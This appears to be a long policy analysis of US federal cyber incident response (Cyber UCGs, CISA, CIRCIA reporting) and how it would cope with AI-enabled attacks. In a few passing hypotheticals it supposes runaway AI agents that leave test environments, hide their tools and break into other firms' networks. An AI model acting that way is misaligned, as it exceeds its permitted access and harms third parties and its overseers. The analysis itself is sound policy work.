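Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese government. Microsoft found some of the hackers' intrusions at telecommunications companies in September 2024, and the press reported them in early October. The White House then called a meeting of deputy secretaries to form a Cyber UCG, according to Nakashima's *White House forms emergency team to deal with China espionage hack*. The Congressional Research Service (2024) gives the date as 8 October. The UCG's task was to give everyone a consistent view of the work of the FBI, CISA and ODNI.

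At that point investigators knew of "about 10 or 12" affected companies, some of them possibly foreign or subsidiaries, and did not know how the hackers had got in. Two months later the group was meeting every day. Officials had confirmed breaches at eight American carriers and thought the campaign had been running for one to two years, according to The Record's *At least 8 US telcos, dozens of countries impacted by Salt Typhoon*. The hackers still had access to the networks. Fortune (2024) reported a breach at a ninth American carrier on 27 December. By the following August the FBI was saying the campaign had targeted some 80 countries, and at least 600 organisations had been notified, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025).

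Poor records again held investigators back. Many of the breached systems lacked proper tools for logging network activity, according to a person familiar with the case cited in Nextgov's *White House convened telecom leaders as details of Chinese espionage hack unfold* (2024). The hackers had also probably entered different companies in different ways, so a fix that worked at one carrier might not work at another. They may also have reached the systems that carriers use for court-approved wiretaps. This was awkward for the FBI, which was leading the investigation and relies on those systems for its own cases.

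Nakashima's list of agencies whose work the group coordinated does not include the NSA. But the NSA joined CISA, the FBI and allied governments in publishing security guidance for carriers, according to Perkins Coie's *Salt Typhoon Cyberattacks*, and it may have helped in other ways that were not made public. In January 2025 the U.S. government sanctioned a Chinese company and an individual for their alleged part in the hacking. The White House does not appear to have announced when, or whether, it disbanded the group.

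### Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare

In May 2021, weeks after the coordinating groups for SolarWinds and Exchange ended, a criminal gang called DarkSide broke into Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. According to Ihme and colleagues, the gang stole 100 gigabytes of data within two hours. The next day it encrypted the company's business computers, and Colonial shut the pipeline as a precaution. Drivers on the East Coast began panic buying. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline on 12 May, five days after closing it.

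Ihme and colleagues report that the White House made the Energy Department the lead agency for the Colonial Pipeline attack, which PPD-41 does not provide for. They could not establish why, and members of Congress asked the same question at a hearing that no one from the department attended. The White House most likely chose Energy because it saw the incident mainly as a fuel shortage. The other agencies still seem to have filled their roles under the directive, since the FBI investigated and CISA offered technical help. Colonial declined CISA's offer because it had already hired Mandiant, a private security firm.

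Ihme and colleagues also state that officials never classed the attack as a significant cyber incident and that no Cyber UCG formed. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether one did. The closure of a pipeline that supplies much of the East Coast seems to easily meet PPD-41's definition of a significant cyber incident. The NSA's role is also uncertain. Ihme and colleagues' timeline lists the agency among the bodies that helped Colonial shut down the hackers' servers on 8 May, but elsewhere they write that intelligence agencies stayed out because of the limits on spying on American companies.

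The article treats the lack of a group as a serious handicap and argues for a permanent agency that would lead regardless of an incident's significance. That would settle who speaks for the government, but Colonial could still have refused CISA's help. New obligations on companies came separately, through pipeline security directives and CIRCIA.

In a similar case in February 2024, a ransomware gang attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims. The attack disrupted prescriptions and payments across the country, and the company eventually notified an estimated 190 million people of the data breach. Again, no Cyber UCG is publicly known to have been formed. According to Ihme and colleagues, CISA probably lacked the information it needed to declare a significant incident, and lawmakers complained that the parent company was slow to share what it knew.

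### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden's May 2021 executive order created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts that examined serious incidents and published lessons. It resembled the federal board that investigates plane crashes, but had no power to compel testimony. It was supposed to convene for any incident that led to a Cyber UCG, but as the Congressional Research Service points out, it never reviewed SolarWinds or the 2021 Exchange attack. Its last report covered a separate 2023 breach of Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

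The board had not finished its planned review of Salt Typhoon when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's, on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office. Administrations have published little from the internal reviews that PPD-41 requires. The best outside assessment is therefore still GAO's, which covers two responses from 2021.

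### No known group in 2025 or 2026

There is no public record of a Cyber UCG formed in 2025 or 2026, either for AI-enabled attacks or for the conflict with Iran. One may have been formed without being made public, but neither CISA nor the FBI mentioned one when they warned about the attacks in late November and early December 2026.

By then, reported cyber incidents had affected dozens of federal departments, state agencies, financial firms and other large companies, according to Greig. Some of the federal breaches may have counted as significant cyber incidents, but that alone would not require anyone to form a group. The Congressional Research Service had already described the criteria as ambiguous and inconsistently applied.

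On 30 November, Caputo (2026) reported in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* that the FBI had launched Countershift, which officials called a "whole-of-government effort" to protect critical infrastructure. White House officials used almost the same phrase for the 2021 groups, but Countershift is an FBI programme, not a Cyber UCG, and its launch did not require a finding that a significant cyber incident had occurred.

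### A faster attack on many victims

The timings in these cases are a poor match for an attack that takes hours.

| Incident | Time before discovery | From public disclosure to a Cyber UCG | How long the group lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | About nine months | Three days | About four months |
| Microsoft Exchange | About two months | 6 to 12 days | Five to six weeks |
| Salt Typhoon | Probably one to two years | A few days | At least eight weeks; no public end date |
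| Colonial Pipeline | About a day | No known group | Not applicable |

Colonial restarted its pipeline in less time than officials took to form the Exchange group. In an AI-enabled attack that moves from one victim to the next within hours, a Cyber UCG would probably form after the first wave of damage and work on recovery, attribution and preventing a repeat. Organizations that could act without the group would have to take the early steps, as CISA and the companies that found the intrusion did in 2020. CISA's emergency directive that year covered only civilian federal agencies.

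Officials could avoid some of the delay by forming a group in advance. The group for the war in Ukraine is a precedent. The Congressional Research Service dates it to 2023 and says it served preparedness as well as response.

Responders may also find it harder to narrow down a long list of victims than they did after SolarWinds. In that case, the Russian hackers had a way into thousands of networks but followed up on only about a hundred. They may have held back to stay hidden, but human spies also have limited time, and AI agents could explore far more networks at once. If they did, the FBI and CISA might have thousands of serious cases and no short list to start from.

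The Exchange incident is the closest precedent for an attack on many small victims. The response worked by acting at scale, with one fix from Microsoft and one court-approved FBI operation covering hundreds of servers. The FBI operation came six weeks after Microsoft's announcement and depended on knowing the exact name and location of each web shell. An AI agent that hid its tools differently on every server, or kept moving them, would make such an operation much harder to design and to describe to a judge.

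In the Exchange response, the government worked closely with Microsoft, whose flawed product had let the hackers in, because only Microsoft could fix it. The developer of a model involved in an attack might be just as indispensable, since it could suspend the attackers' accounts or stop its own runaway agent. If the attackers were running a freely downloadable model on their own machines, the developer could do neither, and the coordinating group would gain much less by inviting it.

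The agencies may also have to handle several emergencies at once. In the spring of 2021, the FBI, CISA and ODNI ran two coordinating groups at the same time for more than a month. That would probably be harder today because CISA has a smaller staff and ODNI no longer has its cyber centre.

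## What CISA and the sector agencies can do for victims

Almost all of CISA's asset response depends on the victim's consent. CISA can order a civilian federal agency to disconnect a compromised program, but it can only advise a power company, a hospital or a model developer to do so. In an AI-enabled attack on many private networks, CISA's usefulness would depend on how many victims asked for help and how many of them it had the staff to help.

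### Help on request

The Homeland Security Act lets CISA provide technical assistance and incident response to companies and public bodies "upon request". CISA does not charge for this help. A victim usually signs an agreement that allows CISA's specialists to examine its network. They search logs and machines for traces of the intruder, analyse any malicious software, and advise on how to shut the intruder out without leaving a second way in. CISA then passes technical details of the attack to other likely targets, usually without naming the victim.

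The same law lets CISA refuse to help a company, and the company cannot challenge the refusal in court. This seldom matters when only a few victims ask for help in a week. If AI agents broke into several hundred organisations over a weekend, CISA would have to choose which to help, and would probably favour those whose failure would hurt the most people.

Large companies tend to call a private security firm first, as Colonial Pipeline did. CISA matters more to small utilities, county governments and rural hospitals that cannot afford such a firm. CISA also funded a centre through which state and local governments exchange warnings, but the funding ended in September 2025 and the centre now charges its members.

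CISA can also warn organisations that have not asked for help. Security researchers and internet companies sometimes tell it that a ransomware gang has entered a network but has not yet locked the files, and CISA staff then warn the victim. They gave more than 2,000 such warnings in 2024. The method works because gangs have usually spent hours or days inside a network before doing damage. AI agents could shorten that period, leaving CISA less time to warn victims.

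### Orders to civilian federal agencies

The 2014 statute on the security of government systems lets the Department of Homeland Security issue binding directives to civilian agencies, and CISA issues them on the department's behalf. A binding operational directive sets a standing requirement, such as a deadline for fixing known flaws. An emergency directive responds to a particular threat and can require any lawful action on an agency's systems. In 2020, for example, CISA used one to order agencies to disconnect SolarWinds' software. Neither kind of directive applies to military and intelligence networks, other national security systems, Congress or the courts. Since 2021 CISA has also been able to search civilian agencies' networks for intruders without asking first.

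These directives can affect a model developer indirectly. CISA could tell every civilian agency to stop using a particular model, much as Homeland Security made agencies remove Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2017. The developer would lose federal business, and other customers might stop using the model too. But the developer could still offer it to everyone else, including the attackers.

In June 2026, just after the president signed Executive Order 14409, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, promised new binding directives on software flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The directive that followed shortened the deadlines for patching. Under a 2021 directive, agencies had generally had two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw that hackers were already exploiting. The new directive also tells agencies to plan first against the most devastating attacks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *New CISA directive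 will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says*). Many private companies use CISA's list of exploited flaws as a guide, but the deadlines do not bind them.

### Subpoenas to find the owners of vulnerable systems

CISA often finds a vulnerable industrial machine on the internet without knowing who owns it, because the machine's internet address identifies only the service provider. Since 2021, CISA has been able to get the customer's name and contact details by sending the provider an administrative subpoena, a demand for records that does not need a judge's approval.

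Congress kept this subpoena power narrow. The flaw must affect the kind of equipment used in critical infrastructure, so phones and home computers do not count. CISA must coordinate with the Justice Department to avoid interfering with an investigation, and it must notify the equipment's owner within seven days of identifying them. The owner does not have to fix the flaw. CISA cannot use this subpoena to obtain a model developer's logs or an attacker's instructions to a model, because the FBI is responsible for obtaining those.

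Each subpoena can cover no more than 20 devices or systems. This limit protects customers' privacy and causes little difficulty when CISA is looking for the owners of a few exposed water pumps. But if an AI agent found a flaw in several thousand industrial controllers, CISA would need hundreds of subpoenas, so it would probably have to rely on public warnings and on providers willing to forward messages to their customers.

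### Declaring a significant incident

The Homeland Security secretary can declare a significant incident, which mainly provides money and coordination. The secretary must decide personally and can do so before an imminent attack begins. The definition of harm closely follows PPD-41's, but it excludes incidents on national security systems and on military and intelligence networks. The secretary must publish the declaration within 72 hours, without naming any affected private company.

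A declaration makes the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund available. The fund can pay for CISA's own work, such as hunting for intruders and analysing malicious software. It can also give public and private victims grants for new equipment, software or technical contractors. Congress gave the fund $20 million a year from 2022 to 2026, or $100 million in total, and the money remains available until 30 September 2028. The power to make declarations expires in November 2028 unless Congress renews it.

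No secretary appears to have made a public declaration so far, so most or all of the money may still be available. Even the full $100 million would compensate victims for little of their losses in a major attack, since the one on Change Healthcare cost its parent company about $3 billion in 2024. The fund is better suited to hiring responders quickly when CISA's own teams are busy. A declaration gives CISA no new power over the companies it helps.

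### The sector agencies

A 2021 law requires the sector agencies to assess risks in their industries, share information and support the response to incidents. Not all of them have prepared well for AI. They had to submit initial assessments of AI risks by January 2024, but GAO found that Homeland Security's guidance did not require them to fully measure how much harm an attack could cause or how likely it was. Without those estimates, an agency can list the ways AI might threaten its sector but has little basis for deciding which to prepare for first.

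Whether a sector agency can give orders in an emergency depends on the laws that regulate its industry, and these differ greatly.

**Power.** If the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the Energy secretary can order utilities to take measures to protect or restore the grid, for up to 15 days at a time. For a cyberattack, the law requires "a malicious act using electronic communication". A gang's use of AI agents to attack the grid would clearly qualify. An agent that broke in while pursuing a permitted task might not, because nobody meant harm. The secretary could then still use an older power, which does not require malice, to order generators to run and networks to connect. No president is publicly known to have declared a grid security emergency.

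**Water.** The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is the lead federal agency for water. Drinking-water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their electronic systems and write emergency plans. In March 2023 the EPA tried to have state inspectors check water systems' cybersecurity as well. Three states and the industry's associations sued, a federal appeals court put the plan on hold, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The EPA can still issue emergency orders if contamination or a deliberate attack threatens people's health and state and local authorities have not acted. These orders could help after hackers have interfered with a treatment plant, but they are poorly suited to improving the defences of thousands of small systems beforehand.

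**Health.** The Department of Health and Human Services can fine hospitals that break its security rules for patient records, and its Food and Drug Administration can order recalls of dangerous medical devices. Neither power lets the department direct a hospital's defence during an attack, but it can get money to providers. After the attack on Change Healthcare, the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, advanced more than $3 billion to hospitals, doctors and other providers that had trouble getting paid.

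Powers over pipelines are divided oddly within the Department of Homeland Security. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, can issue immediate security directives to pipeline and rail companies. The secretary can therefore give a pipeline company binding orders through TSA but can only offer it help through CISA.

### Model developers and the proposal for an AI sector

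A model developer can ask CISA for help like any other company, most naturally as part of the information technology sector. But CISA cannot force it to suspend an attacker's account, switch off an agent or hold back a model. No sector agency has emergency power over AI companies like the Energy Department's power over utilities.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit, proposed in August 2026 that the president make AI its own critical infrastructure sector. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) defines the sector as the organisations, facilities and technologies whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. The sector would include models, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI services to customers.

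ARI applies a four-part test that CISA had suggested for new sectors. The candidate must consist of assets or networks with common functions, and disrupting it must be capable of causing debilitating harm. Existing rules and institutions must be failing to manage its risks, and it must stand to gain from the coordination that sector status brings. ARI's main argument is that many other industries depend on models built by a handful of companies, so a flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it.

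The argument is persuasive for the models but weaker for ARI's proposed sector as a whole, because a chip factory and a model developer face very different attacks, and the existing sectors already cover much of the hardware. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (June 2026) proposes a narrower seventeenth sector under CISA, made up of AI data centres, with federal security standards and more money and staff for the agency. That would protect the buildings where models run, but it would do less about an agent that leaves its test environment and attacks someone else.

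ARI wants CISA to lead the proposed AI sector. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal with Terrence Kelly, said CISA has a legal mission to protect infrastructure, already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross industries. Critical infrastructure status would also give companies access to federal services, often free, including incident response, security software and rapid threat intelligence. CISA can already offer some of these to a developer that asks, so much of the gain would come from higher priority and from officials and companies knowing each other before an attack. Designation alone would not let CISA order developers to act. ARI separately asks Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security standards.

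Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that he expects frontier models to become critical infrastructure eventually, in a new or existing sector. But he predicted a fight over which department would lead, since Commerce and the Treasury have had larger roles in the administration's AI policy. He said the space industry's push for the same status had stalled partly over who would own it. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, also thinks companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will end up with the designation. But he has doubts about the sector system they would join, because the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

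CISA may have a quicker way to bring the leading AI developers into a sector than waiting for the president to create a new one. In July 2026 Homeland Security introduced a programme called ANCHOR-CI, under which CISA can quickly bring companies and officials together to deal with a new threat. According to Hayden, it also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so CISA could add the developers to the information technology sector. The programme replaces arrangements for such meetings that the administration scrapped in 2025, and Kolasky considers it an open question whether it will work better.

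The administration has also planned an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, through which companies would exchange warnings about threats. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as the first such centre for a technology rather than a sector, which fits the government's view that AI security concerns every industry. The plan had no timetable. The centre could pass a warning from one developer to thousands of utilities, but its members would decide what to share.

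### CISA's staff and money

CISA had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and about 2,400 a year later. The more than one thousand people who left included key experts in AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA planned to hire about 300 people in 2026, which would replace perhaps three in ten of those it lost. But the president's budget for the following year proposed cutting as much as $707 million and 766 full-time posts, according to Axios, though Congress decides how much the agency receives.

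CISA also lacked senior leaders in May 2026. It had no permanent director, and Trump had not named a new candidate after the previous nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew. Nobody had replaced the chief AI officer, who left in 2025. One industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to give threat intelligence to. In a fast-moving attack, that confusion could do as much damage as the loss of technical skill, because CISA's warnings depend on what companies report to it.

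Andersen has insisted that CISA is ready. At a conference in June, he pointed out that Executive Order 14409 mentions CISA throughout, and said the agency would take part in all the main areas of the government's AI security work. The order gives CISA a role in guidance on defending civilian federal networks and in getting AI-based defences to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. CISA was also to help the Treasury set up a clearinghouse for software flaws.

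These tasks show that the White House still had work for CISA, but CISA may not have had the staff to do it. Its record in the autumn is somewhat reassuring, because it responded to numerous AI-driven intrusions and published technical advice on the tools behind them. However, those incidents were spread over weeks, and none is publicly known to have stopped an essential service across a region. Restoring the old staff numbers might not be enough, since some experts doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts.

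### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026, while CISA was shrinking, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body to plan for threats from AI. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The vice president and the secretaries of Defense and the Treasury were also to serve. The group reports to the president and the White House chief of staff.

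Under its charter, the White House's AI task force is to plan for AI-enabled threats while preventing overregulation. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the members formally adopted the charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. They also asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks in three areas, one of which is cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The task force's own report is to recommend how agencies can respond better under their existing powers. The report might therefore settle who does what in an emergency, but it is unlikely to give CISA the authority it lacks over private companies.

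The leaders took a harder tone with AI companies, warning that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. A White House task force cannot fine a company or take it to court, so an agency with statutory authority, such as Ferguson's, would have to carry out the threat.

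The task force's remit overlaps with CISA's. Trump said the task force would coordinate the government's engagement with critical infrastructure organisations, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). NSM-22 gave CISA a similar job in 2024. Geller reported that officials were still leaving CISA out of their public discussions of the task force in November, and none of the leaders and members Riley lists comes from Homeland Security. CISA's staff may be contributing out of public view, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, was to run a working group with Clayton, but Cairncross left the government in November.

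Asset response depends on victims coming forward, and the task force has begun to address this problem. On 12 November its members discussed how to encourage infrastructure companies to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Companies already have some protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping and surveillance rules. That law was due to expire in December 2026. If Congress lets it lapse, many companies' lawyers will probably advise them to share less, which would leave CISA with less information when it warns the next victim.

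## What CIRCIA would require victims and model developers to report

Congress passed CIRCIA, the incident-reporting act, in March 2022 so that CISA would no longer have to rely on victims to report attacks voluntarily. CISA was still relying on voluntary reports in December 2026 because the act's reporting duties begin only when a final rule takes effect. The rule still appeared to be under review at the White House. If the final version resembles the 2024 proposal, it will require the large model developers to report serious attacks on their own systems, but not attacks that other people carry out with their models.

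### Why Congress acted

American companies already had many reports to file before CIRCIA. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), counted more than three dozen federal requirements, on top of data-breach laws in all 50 states. Most applied to one industry or protected one interest, such as patients' privacy, and the deadlines and recipients varied widely. No agency was responsible for comparing incidents across sectors. If the same hackers attacked a bank, a pipeline and a hospital in one week, three agencies might each learn of one victim. A Senate committee complained in 2021 that no federal agency could see all the attacks on critical infrastructure from day to day.

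AI-enabled attacks make this gap more costly, because an early report from the first victim could help protect many of the others.

### Deadlines and records

The U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022) gives a covered entity (an organisation that the rule obliges to report) 72 hours to tell CISA about a substantial incident. The 72 hours start when the organisation "reasonably believes" that such an incident has occurred, which may be long after the break-in. If a hospital noticed odd logins on Monday morning but had no good reason to think the intruder took patient records until Wednesday morning, it would have until Saturday morning to report. The statute forbids CISA from shortening the deadline, however fast attackers become.

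A covered entity that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours. This applies even if the attack did too little damage to count as substantial, or if the attacker only threatened damage. An insurer or a professional negotiator may make the payment and file the report, but the victim remains responsible for reporting it. A victim that pays within the first 72 hours can report the attack and the payment together.

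First reports will often lack detail, so the act also requires updates. The victim must promptly send CISA any substantial new or different information until it notifies the agency that the incident is over and its effects have been fully dealt with. In an AI-enabled attack, the most useful facts may come in these updates, such as an investigator's finding that one AI agent tried the same stolen password on 40 systems.

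Under the proposed rule, victims would have to keep evidence for at least two years after the last required report. The evidence includes network logs, copies of malicious software, messages exchanged with the attacker and any report by an outside investigator. But victims would not have to create records they do not already have, so the rule would not have fixed the poor logging at the carriers that Salt Typhoon breached.

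### If a company does not report

When CISA has reason to think that a covered entity has hidden an incident, it can ask the entity for information. If the entity does not answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director may issue a subpoena, a decision the director cannot delegate. If the entity ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who may sue to enforce it. A court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

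This process is slow for an emergency. A company has three days to report and then another three to answer CISA's request, so CISA could not issue a subpoena until at least six days after the company realised that it had a substantial incident. The act sets no fine for simply missing the deadline, although lying in a report is a crime and a federal contractor could lose the right to bid for government work. State and local governments would have to report too, but CISA could not subpoena them.

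Companies have a reason to answer CISA's first request, because CISA must give their reply the same legal protection as an ordinary report. If CISA has to use a subpoena, its director may pass the answers to the Attorney General for criminal prosecution or to a regulator for enforcement.

### Who would see a report

CISA must make each report available within 24 hours to the relevant sector agencies and to "other appropriate Federal agencies". Under the act, the president, or someone the president designates, decides which agencies those are and whether they should receive reports sooner. The FBI would be an obvious choice, since the act allows officials to use reports to investigate and prosecute the crimes behind them. A president could also add the NSA or Cyber Command without asking Congress. Once the rule takes effect, any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident must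 in turn send it to CISA within 24 hours.

The U.S. Code limits officials' use of the reports to purposes such as investigating crimes, cybersecurity, identifying threats and software flaws, and dealing with specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. No federal, state or local body may use information obtained solely from a company's report to CISA to regulate that company, unless the body lets companies meet its own reporting requirements by filing with CISA. A regulator therefore could not penalise a model developer, or delay its next model, based on a CIRCIA report alone. But officials may draw on the reports when they write general cybersecurity rules, so a series of reports could help justify a later rule for all developers.

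The act also exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests, bars courts from admitting them as evidence, and bars lawsuits against a company merely for filing one. These protections do not cover the underlying facts. An injured customer can still demand the company's own logs, for example, even if they show that it ignored a warning.

CISA must check each report immediately for signs of a continuing threat and share technical warnings with others at risk, without naming the victim. When a reported attack is also a significant cyber incident, CISA must review what happened and circulate advice on preventing similar incidents. These reviews would partly make up for the loss of the Cyber Safety Review Board, although CISA would often be reviewing incidents in which it had led the asset response.

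### Who the 2024 proposal would cover

An organisation in any of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors could come under the proposed rule in two ways. One is by being too large to count as a small business under federal standards, which set limits on staff or revenue for each industry.

The other is to meet a test for a particular sector, whatever the organisation's size. These tests would bring in:

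- hospitals with at least 100 beds, and smaller "critical access" hospitals, which are often the only source of emergency care in a rural area;
- water systems that serve more than 3,300 people;
- state and local governments with populations of 50,000 or more;
- banks, telephone and internet providers, and many power companies.

CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 entities and cost $2.6 billion from 2023 to 2033, with industry paying a little over half. It expected about 210,000 reports in that period, but made that estimate before AI agents were doing much of the hacking. If break-ins keep rising as they did in autumn 2026, the number of reports could be far higher, and a smaller CISA would have to read them.

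### What counts as a substantial incident

Under the proposal, an incident would be substantial if it led to any of four results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems;
- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
- unauthorised access to its systems through a supplier, such as a cloud company, or through tampered software.

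CIRCIA would likely require victims to report a ransomware attack that locked a utility out of its industrial controls, or a long outage of a service that customers use. It probably would not require them to report a brief website failure, or malicious software that an antivirus program caught before it could run.

An incident must cause actual harm to be reportable under CIRCIA, whereas PPD-41 also covers imminent danger and perhaps an unexploited software flaw. A frontier model's discovery of a serious flaw could therefore trigger a federal response without anyone being required to report it under CIRCIA.

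A victim's duty to report would not depend on whether the attacker used AI. Congress told CISA to consider how sophisticated or novel an attacker's tactics were, but the agency decided to leave that out of its test for which incidents must be reported. It reasoned that crude methods can do great damage, that old methods come back, and that a victim may not know at first what kind of attack it faces. This is sensible for AI-enabled attacks, because victims might lose days if they had to establish whether an AI agent was responsible before reporting.

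### Whether a model developer would have to report

The large American developers would almost certainly be covered entities under the proposal. They fit most naturally in the information technology sector, and their revenue is far above the limit for a small software business. A smaller developer would also be covered if it knowingly supplied software or services to the federal government, or sold certain kinds of software with privileged access to computers, which some coding agents have.

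A president could create a separate AI sector, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, but that might not change who must report. CIRCIA's definition of a covered entity refers to the sectors in a 2013 directive, so lawyers could dispute whether a new sector would count.

A developer that is a covered entity does not have to report every crime that involves its model, because the U.S. Code defines a covered incident as one "experienced by a covered entity". If a gang pays for an account and uses the model to break into a power company, the power company has experienced an incident. The developer's systems have worked normally, so it does not have to report anything, even if it can see the gang's instructions. CISA could not close this gap in the final rule, because the wording comes from the statute. It also could not use a CIRCIA subpoena to demand the developer's records of the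 gang, since these subpoenas are for companies that may have failed to report their own incidents.

The table applies the 2024 proposal to several cases. It assumes that every organisation in it is a covered entity.

| Event | Would the developer have to report? | Would anyone else? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer uses the model to attack a power company | No | The power company, if the incident is substantial |
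| A user tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards | Probably not | Only a victim that suffers a substantial incident |
| A thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Yes, as a substantial loss of confidentiality | Probably not |
| An intruder hacks the developer and uses its systems to enter customers' networks | Yes | Each customer whose network the intruder entered |
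| The developer's own agent breaks into another firm | Only if it also seriously affects the developer's systems | The other firm, if the incident is substantial |

The proposal exempts security tests only if the system's owner or operator specifically requested them. Even if the agent in the last case was carrying out a security test, OpenAI could not rely on this exemption for a break-in at Hugging Face, which had not requested a test. Hugging Face would have to report the break-in if it were a covered entity and the incident met the reporting threshold. For harm to the developer's own systems, the proposal applies "regardless of cause", which favours reporting even when no outsider was involved. But the incident must also have occurred "without lawful authority", and a developer could argue that an agent it had deployed on its own machines had permission to be there.

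Developers may report misuse voluntarily, and CIRCIA gives voluntary reports the same protections as compulsory ones. However, it does not override the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts when providers may disclose what their customers write and store. Where that law covers conversations with an AI model, a developer would need a legal basis other than CIRCIA to include them in its report.

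### What a report would reveal about AI

A full report under the proposed rule would describe the flaws the attacker used, the victim's defences, the attacker's methods and any known details of who was responsible. It would also include technical traces of the intrusion and samples of any malicious software. None of the required items is specifically about AI. CISA could add a question about AI fairly easily, because the proposal also requires any other information requested on the online form, and Congress exempted CIRCIA from the usual White House clearance for new government forms.

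On 9 November 2026 CISA announced a new version of its existing incident reporting form. Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*, explains that the form includes questions about whether an incident involved malicious software, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques or an insider. Its terms come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, so that analysts can compare reports and identify attacks on different organisations that belong to the same campaign. CISA estimates that the form takes 30 minutes to complete, including gathering the information. Neither Pogorelec nor Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, mentions a question about AI. CISA did not say whether it would use this form under the final rule.

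Consistent terms should help with AI-enabled attacks, because one framework used against many victims may leave similar traces at each. They will be less useful for establishing that AI was involved. The catalogue has an entry for obtaining AI tools, but attackers do that before they reach the victim's network. The victim sees the results, such as hundreds of slightly different login attempts within a minute, and may suspect an AI agent but be unable to prove it. The model's developer may have proof in its records, but CIRCIA would not require the developer to report it.

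### Objections and missed deadlines

CISA published its proposal on 4 April 2024, about three weeks late, and received hundreds of comments. The law required a final rule within 18 months. CISA missed that deadline in October 2025, and the date slipped to May 2026, according to The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*. In February 2026 the agency invited further comment and scheduled public meetings, but cancelled them because Homeland Security's funding had lapsed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). The meetings took place in June. By July CISA was aiming to finish the rule by September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

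*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) summarises what companies said in June. Many wanted CISA to drop the size test, which would cover a large company in a critical sector even if an attack affected only systems unrelated to critical infrastructure. Several warned that the definition of a substantial incident would flood the agency with reports of little value.

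The second complaint has some merit when CISA is short of staff. But if the final rule raises the reporting threshold, some campaigns run by AI agents will be harder to detect. Such a campaign might do modest damage at each of several hundred companies, and CISA would see the pattern only if enough of them reported.

Companies also disliked having to report the same attack several times. CIRCIA exempts a company that must give another federal agency similar information on a similar timetable, if that agency has an agreement to share the reports with CISA. The 2024 proposal identified no existing requirement that would qualify. In September 2026 Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said the government had given this problem "a lot of attention", according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Meanwhile, the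 government was finishing rules that will give federal contractors 72 hours to report breaches involving sensitive but unclassified government information, according to Starks's *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (2026). A model developer that handles such information for an agency could have to report under both those rules and CIRCIA.

Another objection was that the reports would be worth stealing. CISA would hold descriptions of thousands of companies' systems and defences, including flaws they had not yet fixed. The act requires CISA to protect the reports to at least the government's "moderate" security standard, which may not reassure companies after several federal departments disclosed breaches within a few months. According to Fein and colleagues, CISA acknowledged the concern and invited suggestions for collecting less information. It made no firm commitments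 on any of these points. When speakers wanted a narrower rule, officials often asked them to propose wording.

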